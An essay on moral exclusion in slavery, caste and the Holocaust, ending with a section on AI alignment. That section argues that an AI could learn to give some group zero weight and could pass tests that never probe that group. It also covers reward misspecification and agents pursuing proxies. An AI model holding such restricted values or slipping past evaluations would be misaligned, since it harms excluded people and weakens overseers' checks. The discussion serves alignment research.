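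This argument assumes that honourable men do not knowingly act against their principles. Patrick Henry is a counterexample, because he called slavery repugnant to humanity but kept his slaves. His view also disproves Taney's statement that nobody at the time of the founding thought of disputing that Black people were inferior and might justly be enslaved. Jefferson's draft of the Declaration is stronger evidence against that statement. In a passage that Congress deleted, Jefferson accused the king of violating enslaved Africans' rights to life and liberty, and of keeping open a market where "MEN" were bought and sold.

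Stephens's account of the founders also contradicts Taney's. Four years after the decision, Stephens told his audience that most of the leading founders had considered slavery wrong in principle. Both men were defending slavery, but Taney's argument depended on the founders having agreed with him, while Stephens said they had been mistaken.

Other critics pointed to the law. According to an editor's introduction to Taney's opinion, five states had allowed African Americans to vote, which made them citizens of those states and therefore of the United States. The introduction also reports that Lincoln accused Taney of being the first person to claim that the founders had left Black people out of the Declaration. Half a century earlier, Judge Tucker had read a different document, Virginia's bill of rights, in much the same way. In an 1857 speech, Lincoln said that the founders had meant the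 Declaration to include all men, without claiming that all men were equal in every respect.

Taney's argument from membership depended on other people's belief that the descendants of African slaves were different by nature. He wrote that Congress could naturalize an immigrant from any foreign people, and Native Americans as well. In his account, only the descendants of African slaves could never join, although many of their families had been in the country for generations. To explain this, he cited laws against intermarriage as proof that the founding generation had considered them a "subordinate and inferior class of beings". Taney said it was not the court's business to decide whether that belief was just. The publisher John Van Evrie was less reserved. In his introduction to *The Dred Scott decision*, he called the ruling the most momentous event on the continent apart from the Declaration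 of Independence.

The philosopher Charles Mills took a similar view of what the founders meant, and condemned them for it. In social contract theories, free and equal people agree on the rules of their society. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), Mills argued that the actual agreement had been among white people, who recognized one another as persons and treated everyone else as "subpersons" with fewer rights. In his view, "all men" meant white men, so slavery did not violate the principle as most of its supporters understood it.

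Lebron (2026) writes in *Race, Shame, and Tragic Necessity* that a society that openly embraced domination would be evil but would at least have integrity. America instead committed itself to universal dignity while dominating people of African descent, and he thinks it should be ashamed of breaking its own principles.

Mills and Lebron may each be right about different people. Mills's account fits the Virginia delegates who said that slaves were not members of their society, and Lebron's fits Henry and Jefferson. A critic could only tell Henry to live up to what he already believed, but would first have had to persuade the delegates that the principle applied to slaves.

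### Slavery as guardianship

Almost everyone who defended these exclusions claimed they were good for the people excluded. Aristotle thought natural slaves were better off with a master. Sepúlveda promised the Indians humane Christian rulers in place of cruel pagan ones. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, wrote in the 1850s that Black people were grown-up children who needed a master to act as a parent. Taney wrote that Europeans had once thought a Black man might justly be reduced to slavery "for his benefit", though it is unclear whose benefit he meant.

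The claim doesn't require anyone to deny that the slave's interests count. It requires only a false belief about what those interests are.

People who claimed that masters were like guardians seldom accepted the limits of guardianship. A guardian must account for how he manages a child's property, he may not sell the child, and his authority ends when the child grows up. Masters had no such obligations. Lincoln remarked in a note that people had written volumes to prove slavery a very good thing, but nobody had ever tried to get the benefit of it by becoming a slave himself.

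Ambedkar made a similar objection to the idea that the three higher classes were the Shudras' guardians. Its defenders argued that a Shudra did not need learning, wealth or weapons because others would read for him, support him and protect him. Ambedkar asked who would protect the Shudra from his protectors. He wrote that in practice the higher classes kept him poor so that he would depend on them, ignorant so that he could not watch over his own interests, and unarmed so that he could not rebel.

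Bans on education are particularly hard to reconcile with the guardianship argument. Many southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read. Taney cited an 1833 Connecticut law that made it an offence to open a school for Black pupils from other states without local consent. Nobody would have needed to forbid teaching people who could not learn, and a guardian who believes his ward can learn has a duty to teach him.

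### Lower rank or no moral weight

Most of these writers gave the excluded group a lower rank and stopped short of saying that its members did not matter at all.

| Author and group | What the group was not owed | What its members still had |
|---|---|---|
| Aristotle on natural slaves | Freedom from a master | A share in reason and virtue, and a common interest with the master |
| Sepúlveda on the Indians | Political independence | Some reason, and souls worth converting |
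| Preachers on the sons of Ham | Liberty | Descent from Noah, and souls worth saving |
| Stephens on Black Americans | Equality and liberty | A condition that he called the best one for them |
| The *Laws of Manu* on Shudras | Learning, wealth and weapons | In theory, the support of the higher classes |
| Taney on Black Americans | Any right that white people had to respect | Whatever white people chose to grant |

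Taney's formula comes closest to giving people no moral weight, because people who have only the privileges that others choose to give them have no claim of their own. But he was writing about legal rights and describing what he took to be the founders' opinion. He also called Black people "unfortunate" and "unhappy", words that people don't use for tools. As a description of the law, the formula was exaggerated, since courts such as the one that decided *State v. Reed* did protect a slave's life.

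Aristotle may have given slaves less moral weight than the table suggests. In the third book of the *Politics*, he wrote that a master rules mainly for his own benefit and only incidentally for the slave's, because he cannot remain a master if the slave dies. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, however, he said that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave but can be friends with him as a man, since there seems to be some justice between any two people who can share in a law or an agreement. He apparently gave slaves some moral weight, but only as human beings.

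Ambedkar wrote that, in the daily practice of caste, Hindus gave almost no moral weight to the suffering of people outside their own caste. A Hindu's charity "begins with the caste and ends with the caste", and suffering as such "calls for no response". He was writing to provoke reform and surely overstated this, since many Hindus did help people of other castes. But if he was even partly right, people could treat outsiders as having no claim on their sympathy even though the official theory of caste gave every class a place and a protector.

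Even a sincere belief that a group ranks lower can permit almost anything, because ranking a group lower leaves open how much its interests count. Las Casas raised this problem at Valladolid. Sepúlveda had insisted that the war was meant to subjugate the Indians, not to destroy them. Las Casas asked him how many he would be willing to have killed, robbed and driven into the mountains along the way, and where he would draw the line.

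## Exclusion that serves an interest

Most people who defended slavery, caste and conquest belonged to a group that gained from them. Perhaps they gained first and formed a low opinion of their victims later. The dehumanization hypothesis proposes the opposite order, in which people lose moral concern for a group and then harm it.

A planter who thinks little of his slaves' suffering may have bought them because he already thought this, or he may have inherited them, lived well on their labour and come to think it afterwards. His opinion would be the same either way. A researcher can test whether self-interest shapes such opinions by giving only some people something to gain from harming a group, then comparing their views of the group with everyone else's. Historians can't run this experiment, but they can ask whether attitudes harden once people start to profit and soften when the profit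 stops, and whether anyone extends moral concern to a group despite having a lot to lose.

The claim that exclusion serves an interest is more informative if "interest" is limited to things like money, land, labour, food and safety. If it also covers the pleasure of feeling superior to someone, then every exclusion serves an interest and no evidence could count against the claim.

### Conflict, usefulness and a beetle

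In 1990 the psychologist Susan Opotow wrote that people who are morally excluded are seen as nonentities, expendable or undeserving, so harming them seems acceptable or even just. She included mild cases such as discrimination as well as genocide. She thought exclusion grew out of conflict and feeling unconnected to the other group. During a conflict, people draw closer to their own side and worry less about being fair to the other.

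Opotow tested parts of this account using a beetle, an animal few people already feel hostile toward. In one experiment that In-Mind describes, participants who saw the beetle as similar to themselves were more likely to include it in their scope of justice only when the scenario involved little conflict. If people respond to human enemies in the same way, pointing out how much the two sides have in common may do little good until the conflict dies down.

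In *Predicting Protection* (Opotow, 1994), 432 high school students allocated a resource to a beetle and answered questions about whether fairness applied to it. Students who thought the beetle was needy tended to include it in their scope of justice and to protect it. Those who thought it was intelligent tended to exclude it, which Opotow had not expected. The beetle's usefulness had a strong, direct effect on protection that did not depend on whether students thought it was owed fairness. Students protected a useful beetle much as Olmsted's tobacco planter protected his slaves by keeping them out of the ditch.

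The students had no personal stake, and most people don't apply justice to insects anyway. Research on people who have harmed others or eaten animals, or whose group has, is more relevant to the claim.

### After one's own group has killed

Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006), in *Not quite human*, tested whether people see victims as less human on learning that their own group killed them. In one of three experiments, participants read a scenario in which a large number of extraterrestrial aliens died, and humans either were or were not responsible. Participants then rated how much the aliens felt each of 59 emotions, and the researchers compared these answers with earlier ratings of how uniquely human each emotion is. Participants attributed fewer uniquely human emotions to the aliens when humans had killed them. Because the aliens were fictional, participants could not have had an existing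 prejudice against them.

The other two experiments found a broadly similar effect among British participants judging Aboriginal Australians and white Americans judging Native Americans. The effect depended on the participants' own group being responsible for the deaths; knowing that many victims had died was not enough. Responsibility also made participants feel more collective guilt, but their guilt was unrelated to how much they infrahumanized the victims. Castano and Giner-Sorolla suggest that people may pay reparations to a group while thinking it slightly less human.

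A later team led by Sabina Čehajić reported the same pattern among Serbs reminded of the genocide of Bosnian Muslims, and among Chileans of European descent reminded of the harm done to indigenous people. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* argues that the evidence is weaker than these reports suggest. Several of the crucial tests fell short of statistical significance, including the one in Castano and Giner-Sorolla's first experiment. Several samples were small groups of psychology students, and one consisted of teenagers at a single school.

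The same 2025 paper reports three larger, preregistered experiments testing for the effect again. In the first, 252 British residents, 84 in each of three conditions, read about people in Lagos, Nigeria. One version described the harm that climate change does there and stressed Britain's part in it, another blamed oil companies for the same harm, and a third mentioned no harm. Participants then rated how much Lagos residents typically feel each of 16 emotions. The sample gave a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Participants accepted more responsibility when the text stressed Britain's part, but they did not attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to the victims. Those who had read about harm expected the residents to feel more negative emotions. Experiments about exploited fashion workers had the same result.

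Part of the disagreement may come from the list of emotions, which the 2025 team took from Čehajić's. On this list, the uniquely human unpleasant emotions are remorse, guilt, shame and resentment, while sadness, anger and fear are shared with animals. People who think realistically about the victims of a flood or a massacre will expect them to feel more fear than remorse, which can look like infrahumanization on this list. But this should affect both harm conditions about equally, so it can't explain why responsibility mattered in the earlier experiments. Those experiments were about mass killing, and the later ones were about harm that millions of people cause a little at a time. The effect may exist only for mass killing, or small samples may have produced it.

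### Eating the animal in question

The experiments on meat come closer to the ideal test, because they give some participants a benefit and not others. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, asked participants to eat dried beef or dried nuts and then answer questions about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general, and they gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef also indirectly led them to see the cow as less capable of the mental states needed for suffering.

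In the earlier formula, giving the cow lower status reduces its coverage, $s$, while doubting that it can suffer reduces the estimate of what it has at stake, $u$. A person could do either to feel better about eating beef. These participants seem to have lowered the cow's status first and then adjusted their view of its mind to match, although an analysis of indirect effects can't establish the order.

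*Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, 2012) reports three further studies. The first found that people ascribe weaker mental capacities to the animals they consider fit to eat. This might only mean that people prefer to eat animals with simple minds, so the other two studies varied the situation. *Who Denies Animal Mind in Response to the Meat Paradox?* (2024) describes their designs. Meat eaters attributed less mind to farm animals described as on their way to becoming meat than to farm animals described as grazing in a field. In the last study, after being asked to eat gourmet beef, participants attributed less mind to farm animals than they had before, and less than participants asked to eat an apple.

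Bastian and colleagues explain this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their conduct conflicts with their beliefs. Most people like meat but are reluctant to harm things that have minds, and it is easier for them to decide that cows have less of a mind than to give up beef. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the first two studies with larger samples, and their results supported the original conclusions. They did not repeat the third study, which varied what participants expected to eat, so the most direct evidence that people see less mind in an animal when they stand to benefit from it has been checked less than the rest.

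These participants had presumably been eating beef for years, and cows already had a low moral status. The experiments show that a benefit can strengthen an existing exclusion, but not that benefits created it. Still, if a snack can shift people's opinions, the profits from a plantation probably can too.

### Moral disengagement

Thinking less of the victim is only one way to live with having harmed someone. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people usually keep to their moral standards because breaking them brings guilt and self-reproach, and that they can avoid these feelings without giving up the standards. He called this *moral disengagement* and described eight ways of doing it. The examples below are from the Nazi period, most of them from diaries and letters discussed in Pauer-Studer and Velleman's *Distortions of Normativity* (2010).

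| Way of avoiding guilt | Example |
|---|---|
| Citing a worthy purpose | Karl Kretschmer, a pharmacist in a killing unit in Russia, wrote home that the shootings protected the German people's future. |
| Using a milder name | The SS at Auschwitz called a gassing a "special action". |
| Comparing it with something worse | Rolf Heinz Höppner, an SS official, suggested that a "quick-acting agent" would be more humane than letting Jews starve. |
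| Shifting responsibility to superiors | Kretschmer told his wife that he could not say no. |
| Spreading responsibility among many people | Johann Kremer, a doctor, waited outside the gas chamber in case an SS man breathed the fumes, while somebody else released the gas. |
| Ignoring or playing down the harm | Felix Landau, who shot Jews in occupied Poland, recorded burying them among the day's other chores. |
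| Dehumanizing the victims | Himmler called Slavs "human animals". |
| Blaming the victims | Kretschmer called the war a Jewish one and said that the Jews were therefore the first to feel it. |

Only one of the eight requires seeing the victim as less human. This may be why the British participants who read about Lagos did not need to infrahumanize anyone. Each could share the blame for climate change with tens of millions of others.

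Most of these excuses also leave the victim inside the moral circle. A soldier who tells himself that his superiors are responsible can believe that the people he shoots have every right to live. In the formula, their coverage is still 1, and he has persuaded himself only that someone else must answer for their deaths. Someone arguing with him would need to convince him that he is responsible for the killing, since he already agrees that it is terrible.

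### Ordinary moral concepts in Nazi Germany

Pauer-Studer and Velleman ask why morality did not make the Holocaust unthinkable to the thousands of fairly ordinary people who took part. They argue that many perpetrators kept their abstract principles but misapplied them. To apply a principle such as respect for persons, people have to recognize which features of a situation raise a moral question. They learn this from those around them, and in Nazi Germany they learned to notice the wrong features.

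Kremer, for example, did not believe in Nazi race theory. He wrote in his diary that there was no Jewish science, only true or false science, and he lost the chance of a professorship over a paper that contradicted official doctrine. He spent three months at Auschwitz, where he attended 14 gassings that killed over 10,000 people. At first they horrified him. He also picked out starving prisoners whose organs he wanted to study. As they lay on the dissecting table, he asked them how much weight they had lost, and then an orderly killed them. Doctors at the camp compared choosing whom to gas with battlefield triage, and spoke of preventing epidemics. Kremer kept the professional standards of a medical researcher, including a devotion to truth that he was very proud of, but did not ask what he owed, as a doctor, to the prisoners he studied.

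Landau thought of himself as a good worker. He wrote that he had little inclination to shoot defenceless people, "even if they are only Jews", and would have preferred honest combat. He wondered what the people digging their own graves were thinking, and remembered facing machine guns himself during a failed coup in Vienna in 1934. He found it strange that he felt no pity. He then wrote about tidying the building and noted that everyone admired his work.

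Pauer-Studer and Velleman conclude that Landau did not dehumanize Jews, since he reflected on their humanity and then treated it as irrelevant to what he had to do. They may be too generous to him, given his use of "only". He also had 20 men shot for refusing to work, and he wanted a German major arrested for saying that the army protected Jews. But if they are right about how he saw his victims, he gave them almost no moral weight even though he had no false belief about what they were and knew that they hoped to live.

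Kretschmer had more doubts and was more ideological. He believed the propaganda that Germans had to destroy the Jews or be destroyed, so he could think of the shootings as self-defence. He saw his revulsion as weakness and tried to cure it by practice. He also assured his wife that he was "not shooting immoderately". Moderation is a virtue, but he sought it between his conscience and outright sadism. His false belief about the war can't fully explain the shootings, because even a war of survival would not ordinarily justify shooting children. He must also have thought that the usual limits on self-defence did not protect these children.

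At Posen, Himmler turned this kind of distortion into a doctrine. He called it a crime against "our own blood" to worry about foreign peoples or give them ideals, and he wanted indifference toward them to become one of the most sacred laws of the future. His listeners could keep their sense of duty and their horror of crime if they accepted that pitying a Russian was a crime.

The perpetrators also had material interests. The speech promised the SS a colony reaching to the Urals and the privilege of guarding its frontier. Kremer noted that men competed to attend the gassings because they got extra vodka, cigarettes, sausage and bread. Kretschmer told his wife that, apart from his "stupid thoughts", the posting was wonderful because he could support the family so well. These rewards help explain why people took part, but not why the regime wanted the killing.

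The history that Pauer-Studer and Velleman summarize partly supports the view that exclusion follows from circumstances. In 1940 Himmler wrote that he rejected the physical extermination of a people, out of inner conviction, as "un-German and impossible". The policy then was expulsion, first to a reservation in Poland and later to some colony overseas. The war closed off one destination after another while bringing millions more Jews under German rule, and in 1941 the regime turned to mass murder. Himmler's view of what was impossible seems to have depended on the available alternatives. But the regime had been driving Jews out of jobs and public life since 1933, before the war, and it faced a "problem" of where to send them only because it had already decided that they could not stay.

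### An interest that belongs to a society

A person can adopt an exclusion that serves an interest without having invented the exclusion or even sharing the interest. Siegel quotes Frederick Douglass, who said in 1881 that every man with a thousand dollars invested in slaves had "a thousand reasons" for describing Black people as fit only for slavery. Slaveholders together owned two billion dollars' worth of slaves, he said, which gave them the means to influence newspapers, churches and politicians.

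Mr Shelby, the slaveholder in Siegel's example, absorbed this opinion from those around him. His debts may explain why he sold two slaves that year, but not why he thought selling them was acceptable.

Siegel considers an objection in Shelby's defense. If a mother has an unreasonable fear of the tap water and warns her child not to drink it, the child is reasonable to believe her. Shelby might seem just as reasonable in believing what his whole society told him. Siegel answers that the mother is trying to inform her child, and that lies between individuals are usually easy to detect. A society's false beliefs about its lower ranks, however, help keep the social order stable, and this prevents people from exposing the falsehoods.

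If Douglass was right, comparing slaveholders with white Southerners who owned nobody could be a misleading test of the interest theory. A researcher who found equal contempt for slaves in both groups might conclude that profit had nothing to do with it, when the second group could have learned its contempt from newspapers and sermons that the first group paid for. But this possibility also makes the theory harder to refute, since its supporters can always trace an exclusion to somebody who once gained by it. The theory is more convincing where, as in Douglass's account, one can name the people who gained and the means they used.

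Siegel also quotes James Baldwin, who said in 1965 that poor white people in the South had learned to take one consolation from their lives, that at least they were not Black. This consolation is an interest of a sort, but counting such interests makes the theory too easy to confirm.

### Exclusion without profit and inclusion at a cost

The Holocaust is also the most serious counterexample to the idea that exclusion serves a material interest. Pauer-Studer and Velleman quote the historian Raul Hilberg, who wrote that the Holocaust was undertaken for its own sake, not as a strategy for reaching "some ulterior goal". Nazi officials argued over whether to use Jews as workers for the war effort, and the regime murdered a great many who could have worked. At Posen, Himmler regretted the labour lost when Soviet prisoners starved. A government that gave Jews zero weight and cared only about winning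 the war would have had the same reason to keep Jewish workers alive. Killing them despite the lost labour looks more like negative weight, in which the victims' destruction is itself the aim.

Exclusion can also outlast the benefits people gained from it. In 2012 the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns whose inhabitants had murdered Jews during the Black Death, around 1349, were more likely than other towns to have attacks on Jews in the 1920s. The Nazi Party also won more votes in them. Many of these towns had no Jewish inhabitants for centuries in between, so parents apparently passed on the hatred even when nobody there had Jewish property to seize or Jewish competitors to drive out.

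However, Voigtländer and Voth found that this persistence was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, where hostility towards outsiders would have been expensive. Interests may therefore affect whether an exclusion survives more than whether it begins, and a prejudice that costs nothing can last for centuries without benefiting anyone.

Britain's campaign against the slave trade is the best-known case of a country extending moral concern to outsiders against its own interest. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery once its Caribbean colonies were in decline and no longer worth much. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the colonies were still valuable when Parliament banned the trade in 1807, so the ban damaged a profitable business. Britain then spent about sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave ships. In 1999 the political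 scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost nearly 2% of national income a year and that about 5,000 Britons died in it.

If people's moral concern only followed their interests, Britain should have continued the slave trade. Any hidden advantage in ending it, such as keeping rival sugar producers short of labour, would have to be very large to cover a cost like that. Kaufmann and Pape also explain how a minority got the country to pay. Religious Dissenters and their allies, who cared intensely about the issue, often held the balance between the main parties, so politicians who wanted office had to satisfy them. The politicians carried the policy through out of self-interest, but the voters who demanded it were asking for something that would cost them money.

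Those voters' feelings for Africans are less clear. Kaufmann and Pape think most of them wanted above all to cleanse their own country of a sin, and were less moved by a sense of community with the people on the ships. Many abolitionists warned that God would punish Britain for the trade. To the extent that they feared this, they were freeing Africans partly for Britain's sake, and the size of the bill overstates how much weight they gave to the Africans themselves.

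## Is restricted scope a separate kind of value error?

Most of the people who forced slaves to work or staffed Auschwitz had learned their values from those around them, including whom to exclude from moral concern. An AI system that learns from what people write and do could learn exclusions in the same way. But researchers who study the risk of AI systems having bad values have mostly worried that a system would lack some concern for everybody.

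Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the best-known argument of this kind in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that human value has more than one dimension "where if just that one thing is lost, the Future becomes null". A powerful mind with nearly all of our values except boredom, our dislike of repetition, might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not care whether the feeling was true, so it would have the feeling without ever discovering anything or helping anyone. A third might make real discoveries with no conscious being to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure this was possible. He added that not every such loss would ruin everything.

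Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that these examples show only that value does not survive "having components of it moved to zero". She expects much smaller errors from systems that learn from many examples. A face without a nose hardly looks human, she points out, but programs that generate faces almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Someone writing down human values from memory might likewise forget boredom, and she guesses that in 2009 this seemed closer to how people would give an AI its values. She asks whether a slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction compared with joy, would be a disaster, and says she cannot think of a slight error that would be.

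In some mathematical models, slight errors in an agent's reward can do great damage. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a large reward for reaching its real goal, but the designer has also given a small reward to a state that is only useful as a step towards that goal. The agent earns more in total by staying at the step forever, because reaching the goal would commit it to spending a very long time elsewhere.

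Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied systems that value everything people value but make the wrong trade-offs. In their example, an AI running a restaurant values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, but could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They proved that such systems can choose any outcome in which nothing people value could improve without something else they value getting worse, including outcomes people would hate. But they showed only that such value systems exist, whereas Grace's point was about what training is likely to produce.

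### Zeros that people already have

A program that learns from photographs of faces learns to draw noses because nearly every face in them has one. Human moralities, by contrast, do have parts missing, mostly in their scope. Hardly anyone lacks all concern for suffering or loyalty, and even Himmler demanded honesty and comradeship within the SS, but a great many people have withheld such concern from some group. If a system had learned its values from Virginia slaveholders in 1800 and copied them perfectly, it would have none of Grace's kind of error, yet its values would still give slaves no claim to liberty. More data of the same sort would only bring an imperfect copy closer to the slaveholders' values.

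Grace also argues that people's values differ, so an AI with values within the human range might be no worse than having some other person in charge. This argument is less reassuring for anyone whom many people exclude from moral concern.

Exclusion may be less likely than this suggests, because developers train AI systems on text from millions of people, who exclude different groups. Few people put any one ordinary human group wholly outside the moral circle, so a system that averaged their views might give each group less weight rather than exclude it. Averaging would protect fish less, because many people leave them out.

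Some people also seem to lack certain concerns entirely. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with perfect experiences inside a machine. These are two of the futures that Yudkowsky considered worthless.

### Dividing 120 units

Suppose an AI system has to divide 120 units of resources among group A, group B and the pursuit of knowledge. Each is worth the logarithm of its share, so every extra unit adds less than the one before, and the correct weights are equal:

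$$V = \ln a + \ln b + \ln k, \qquad a + b + k = 120$$

The system maximizes a sum of this form using its own weights. Giving an extra unit to something with weight $w$ and share $x$ adds about $w/x$ to the sum. The sum is largest when $w/x is equal for all three, so each gets a share in proportion to its weight. The last column shows the value of the resulting division under the correct weights.

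| The system's error | Group A | Group B | Knowledge | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 | 11.07 |
| Knowledge has double weight | 30 | 30 | 60 | 10.90 |
| B counts for a tenth | 57.1 | 5.7 | 57.1 | 9.83 |
| B counts for a hundredth | 59.7 | 0.6 | 59.7 | 7.66 |
| B counts for nothing | 60 | 0 | 60 | Unboundedly bad |
| Knowledge omitted | 60 | 60 | 0 | Unboundedly bad |

Doubling the weight of knowledge causes a loss of only 0.17, which supports Grace's view of small errors. A mild discount on a group isn't especially harmful either, since counting B at one half would cause a loss of about 0.15. But the loss keeps growing as B's weight shrinks, by roughly 2.3 for each tenfold cut, so a group that counts for a millionth is in practice not much better off than one that counts for nothing.

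The infinite loss at zero comes from the logarithm and is only a rough way to represent the fact that people with no food or shelter die. If each share were worth its square root instead, the best division would score 18.97, counting B for a tenth would score 16.23, and excluding B would score 15.49, so the loss from exclusion would be finite.

If value were proportional to resources, a system that counted B at 99% would give B nothing, because it would count each unit as doing slightly more good elsewhere. A slight discount would then be as bad for B as exclusion. B's loss would not lower the total measured with equal weights, since every way of dividing 120 units adds up to 120. The special harm of zero weight therefore depends on diminishing returns. These are a safe assumption for food and medicine, since a first loaf of bread matters more than a hundredth.

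A system can also be wrong about the returns. If value is logarithmic but the system treats it as proportional, counting B at 99% has the same disastrous result as excluding it. The system would still value B's share and prefer a larger share to a smaller one, so this is one of the trade-off errors that Cross and colleagues describe.

### Theorems about unmentioned attributes

The bottom two rows of the table are small cases of a general result. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible level in that state. If one were any higher, the robot could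 lower it and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute.

They illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its owners care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but tell the system to pursue only the first two, which are easier to measure. The total of all four rises for a while and then falls below where it began. In the example this happens whichever two attributes the owners choose.

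A second theorem gives conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to satisfy the first condition.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth points out that the result depends largely on the second condition. In his example, we care equally about happiness and beauty and have 2 units of each. A system that pursues only happiness raises it to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to zero, so the total rises from 4 to about 4.25. The loss of beauty is outweighed because there was little of it to begin with and it couldn't fall below zero. As a better condition, Neth suggests that things will get worse than they are now if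 some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and no gain elsewhere could make up for its falling to that minimum. On most moral views, the welfare of an excluded group easily meets this condition. The group's members have food and homes now, and few of us think that any gain to other people would make up for their losing everything.

Because minimum levels matter, guaranteeing one may protect an excluded group without changing anyone's values, though somebody has to care enough about the group to set the minimum. Suppose a rule guarantees B at least 10 units. A system that gives B no weight will then divide the resources 55, 10 and 55, for a true value of 10.32. This is better for B, and better overall, than giving B a tenth of full weight with no guarantee. With a guarantee of 30 units, the value is 11.01, almost the best possible. Legal rights can work like this, as when the law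 protected a slave's life whatever his master thought it was worth.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the person should revise the robot's goal at regular intervals, before the neglected attributes fall too far. Their model has only one person, who cares about every attribute. When the neglected attribute is the welfare of group B, the person revising the goal may belong to group A and see no need to change it.

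### What makes exclusion different

Omitting knowledge and excluding B have the same result in the table, since each leaves one of three equally important things with nothing. But if the system omits knowledge, members of both groups lose it and have some reason to complain, whereas if it excludes B, the whole loss falls on B and group A's share rises from 40 to 60. The experiments on eating beef suggest that people tend to think less of those they profit from harming, so A's members may come to think the system is right.

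Exclusion is also harder to detect. Suppose testers only ask the system to divide resources between group A and knowledge. The correct answer is an even split, and a system that gives group B no weight will get it right every time. A system that omits knowledge, or gives it double weight, will fail at once. Similarly, asking the Virginia delegates how much liberty mattered to free men would not have revealed what they thought about slaves.

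Including B in a few of the questions may not be enough. If B's interests make a difference in one question out of 200, a system that ignores them can still agree with its testers 99.5% of the time. Cross and colleagues make a similar point with a railway junction where two trains can each go straight or turn, and will crash if both turn. A system may value the other three outcomes exactly as people do but rate the crash highest. They also proved that in a world that varies continuously, limiting the rate of disagreement can't rule out a catastrophe unless the limit is zero. Their proof uses a value function with a thin spike at the worst possible state, which they admit is not very natural. Excluding a group is much more natural, since millions of people have held values that match the right ones except where the group is affected.

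An exclusion may be easier to repair than a missing value, though. A system that already values freedom from pain for group A has most of what it needs to value it for group B, whereas a system with no concern for knowledge would have to learn what knowledge is and how to weigh it against other values. Reformers have often tried to extend values their opponents already held, as Las Casas did when he reminded Sepúlveda that Rome had conquered Spain.

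Widening a morality's scope doesn't always correct it. Someone who comes to care about chickens still has to learn what is good for a chicken. And some moralities, like the caste morality that Ambedkar attacked, have no universal principle to extend.

### Omissions and false beliefs under another name

Formally, restricted scope could be treated as another case of omission. If we list "the welfare of B" as a separate concern, alongside the welfare of A and knowledge, then a system that excludes B has left out one of the three. Neth's version of the model allows this, since an attribute can be the well-being of a single person. He also compares unmentioned attributes to people whom nobody represents when others bargain over resources, which is close to a literal description of an excluded group.

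This is correct, and it's useful because the theorems about omitted attributes then apply unchanged to excluded people. But it hides the fact that B's pain is bad for the same reason as A's. Suppose the system later encounters a group C, such as the speakers of a language that nobody had tested. C would be covered if the designers had fixed the earlier mistake by teaching the system that suffering matters in anyone who can suffer, but not if they had only added "the welfare of B" to a list.

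Separating weight from scope is more useful the more regular people's exclusions are. The formula for concern, weight and scope lets coverage differ for every concern and every being. If coverage varied that freely, stating someone's scope would take as many numbers as listing each being's welfare on each concern, and the separation would only be a relabelling. In practice people mostly exclude whole categories, such as a race, a caste or a species, and often from several concerns at once, so we can predict a lot about what they will do from a short description of whom they exclude.

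Another objection is that many apparent errors of scope are mistakes about facts, such as the belief that slaves hardly felt pain. An AI system might likewise have learned that fish feel nothing. The remedy in such cases is better evidence, and treating them as errors of scope would lead people to try the wrong remedy.

Some exclusions involve no such mistake, as Landau's diary and the survey on farmed animals suggest. As AI systems improve, they may also make fewer factual errors while keeping the same errors of value. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky writes that "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", but that nothing similar corrects a wrong goal. If a system wrongly represented B's members as feeling no pain, it would keep mispredicting how they behave when hurt, and those errors would be a reason to revise the representation. But a system could predict their pain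 perfectly and still give it no weight, in which case there would be no prediction errors to correct it.

That argument is weaker for beings whose feelings are hard to infer from their behavior. Two systems could make identical predictions about what a bee or another AI system will do, yet disagree over whether it feels anything. A false belief about its feelings might therefore last as long as a restriction of scope. One way to tell a false belief from restricted scope is to ask the system to suppose that the being does suffer and see whether the system's choice changes. If it doesn't, the system probably gave the being's suffering little weight.

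Mathematically, we can always redescribe restricted scope as an omission, so it is not a separate kind of error. It is still worth treating as separate in practice, because someone who checked a system's concerns one by one could find them all present, with sensible weights, and miss the restricted scope.

### Bob, Sally and partiality

In the simplest case, Carlsmith imagines two egoists. Bob wants good things for Bob, and Sally wants them for Sally. They could agree completely on what makes a life go well and how much each part matters, yet either would be a disaster for the other if given complete power.

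Carlsmith uses the example to question the idea that value is fragile. People who accept this idea often fear a "paperclipper", an AI that fills the universe with paperclips because nothing else matters to it. If any small difference in values leads to something that bad, he asks, why aren't most humans paperclippers to one another? Many of us want pleasure and status for ourselves first, then for our families and communities, and only then for strangers. He does not accept that most humans are paperclippers, and thinks a great many people would create something far better than a universe of paperclips.

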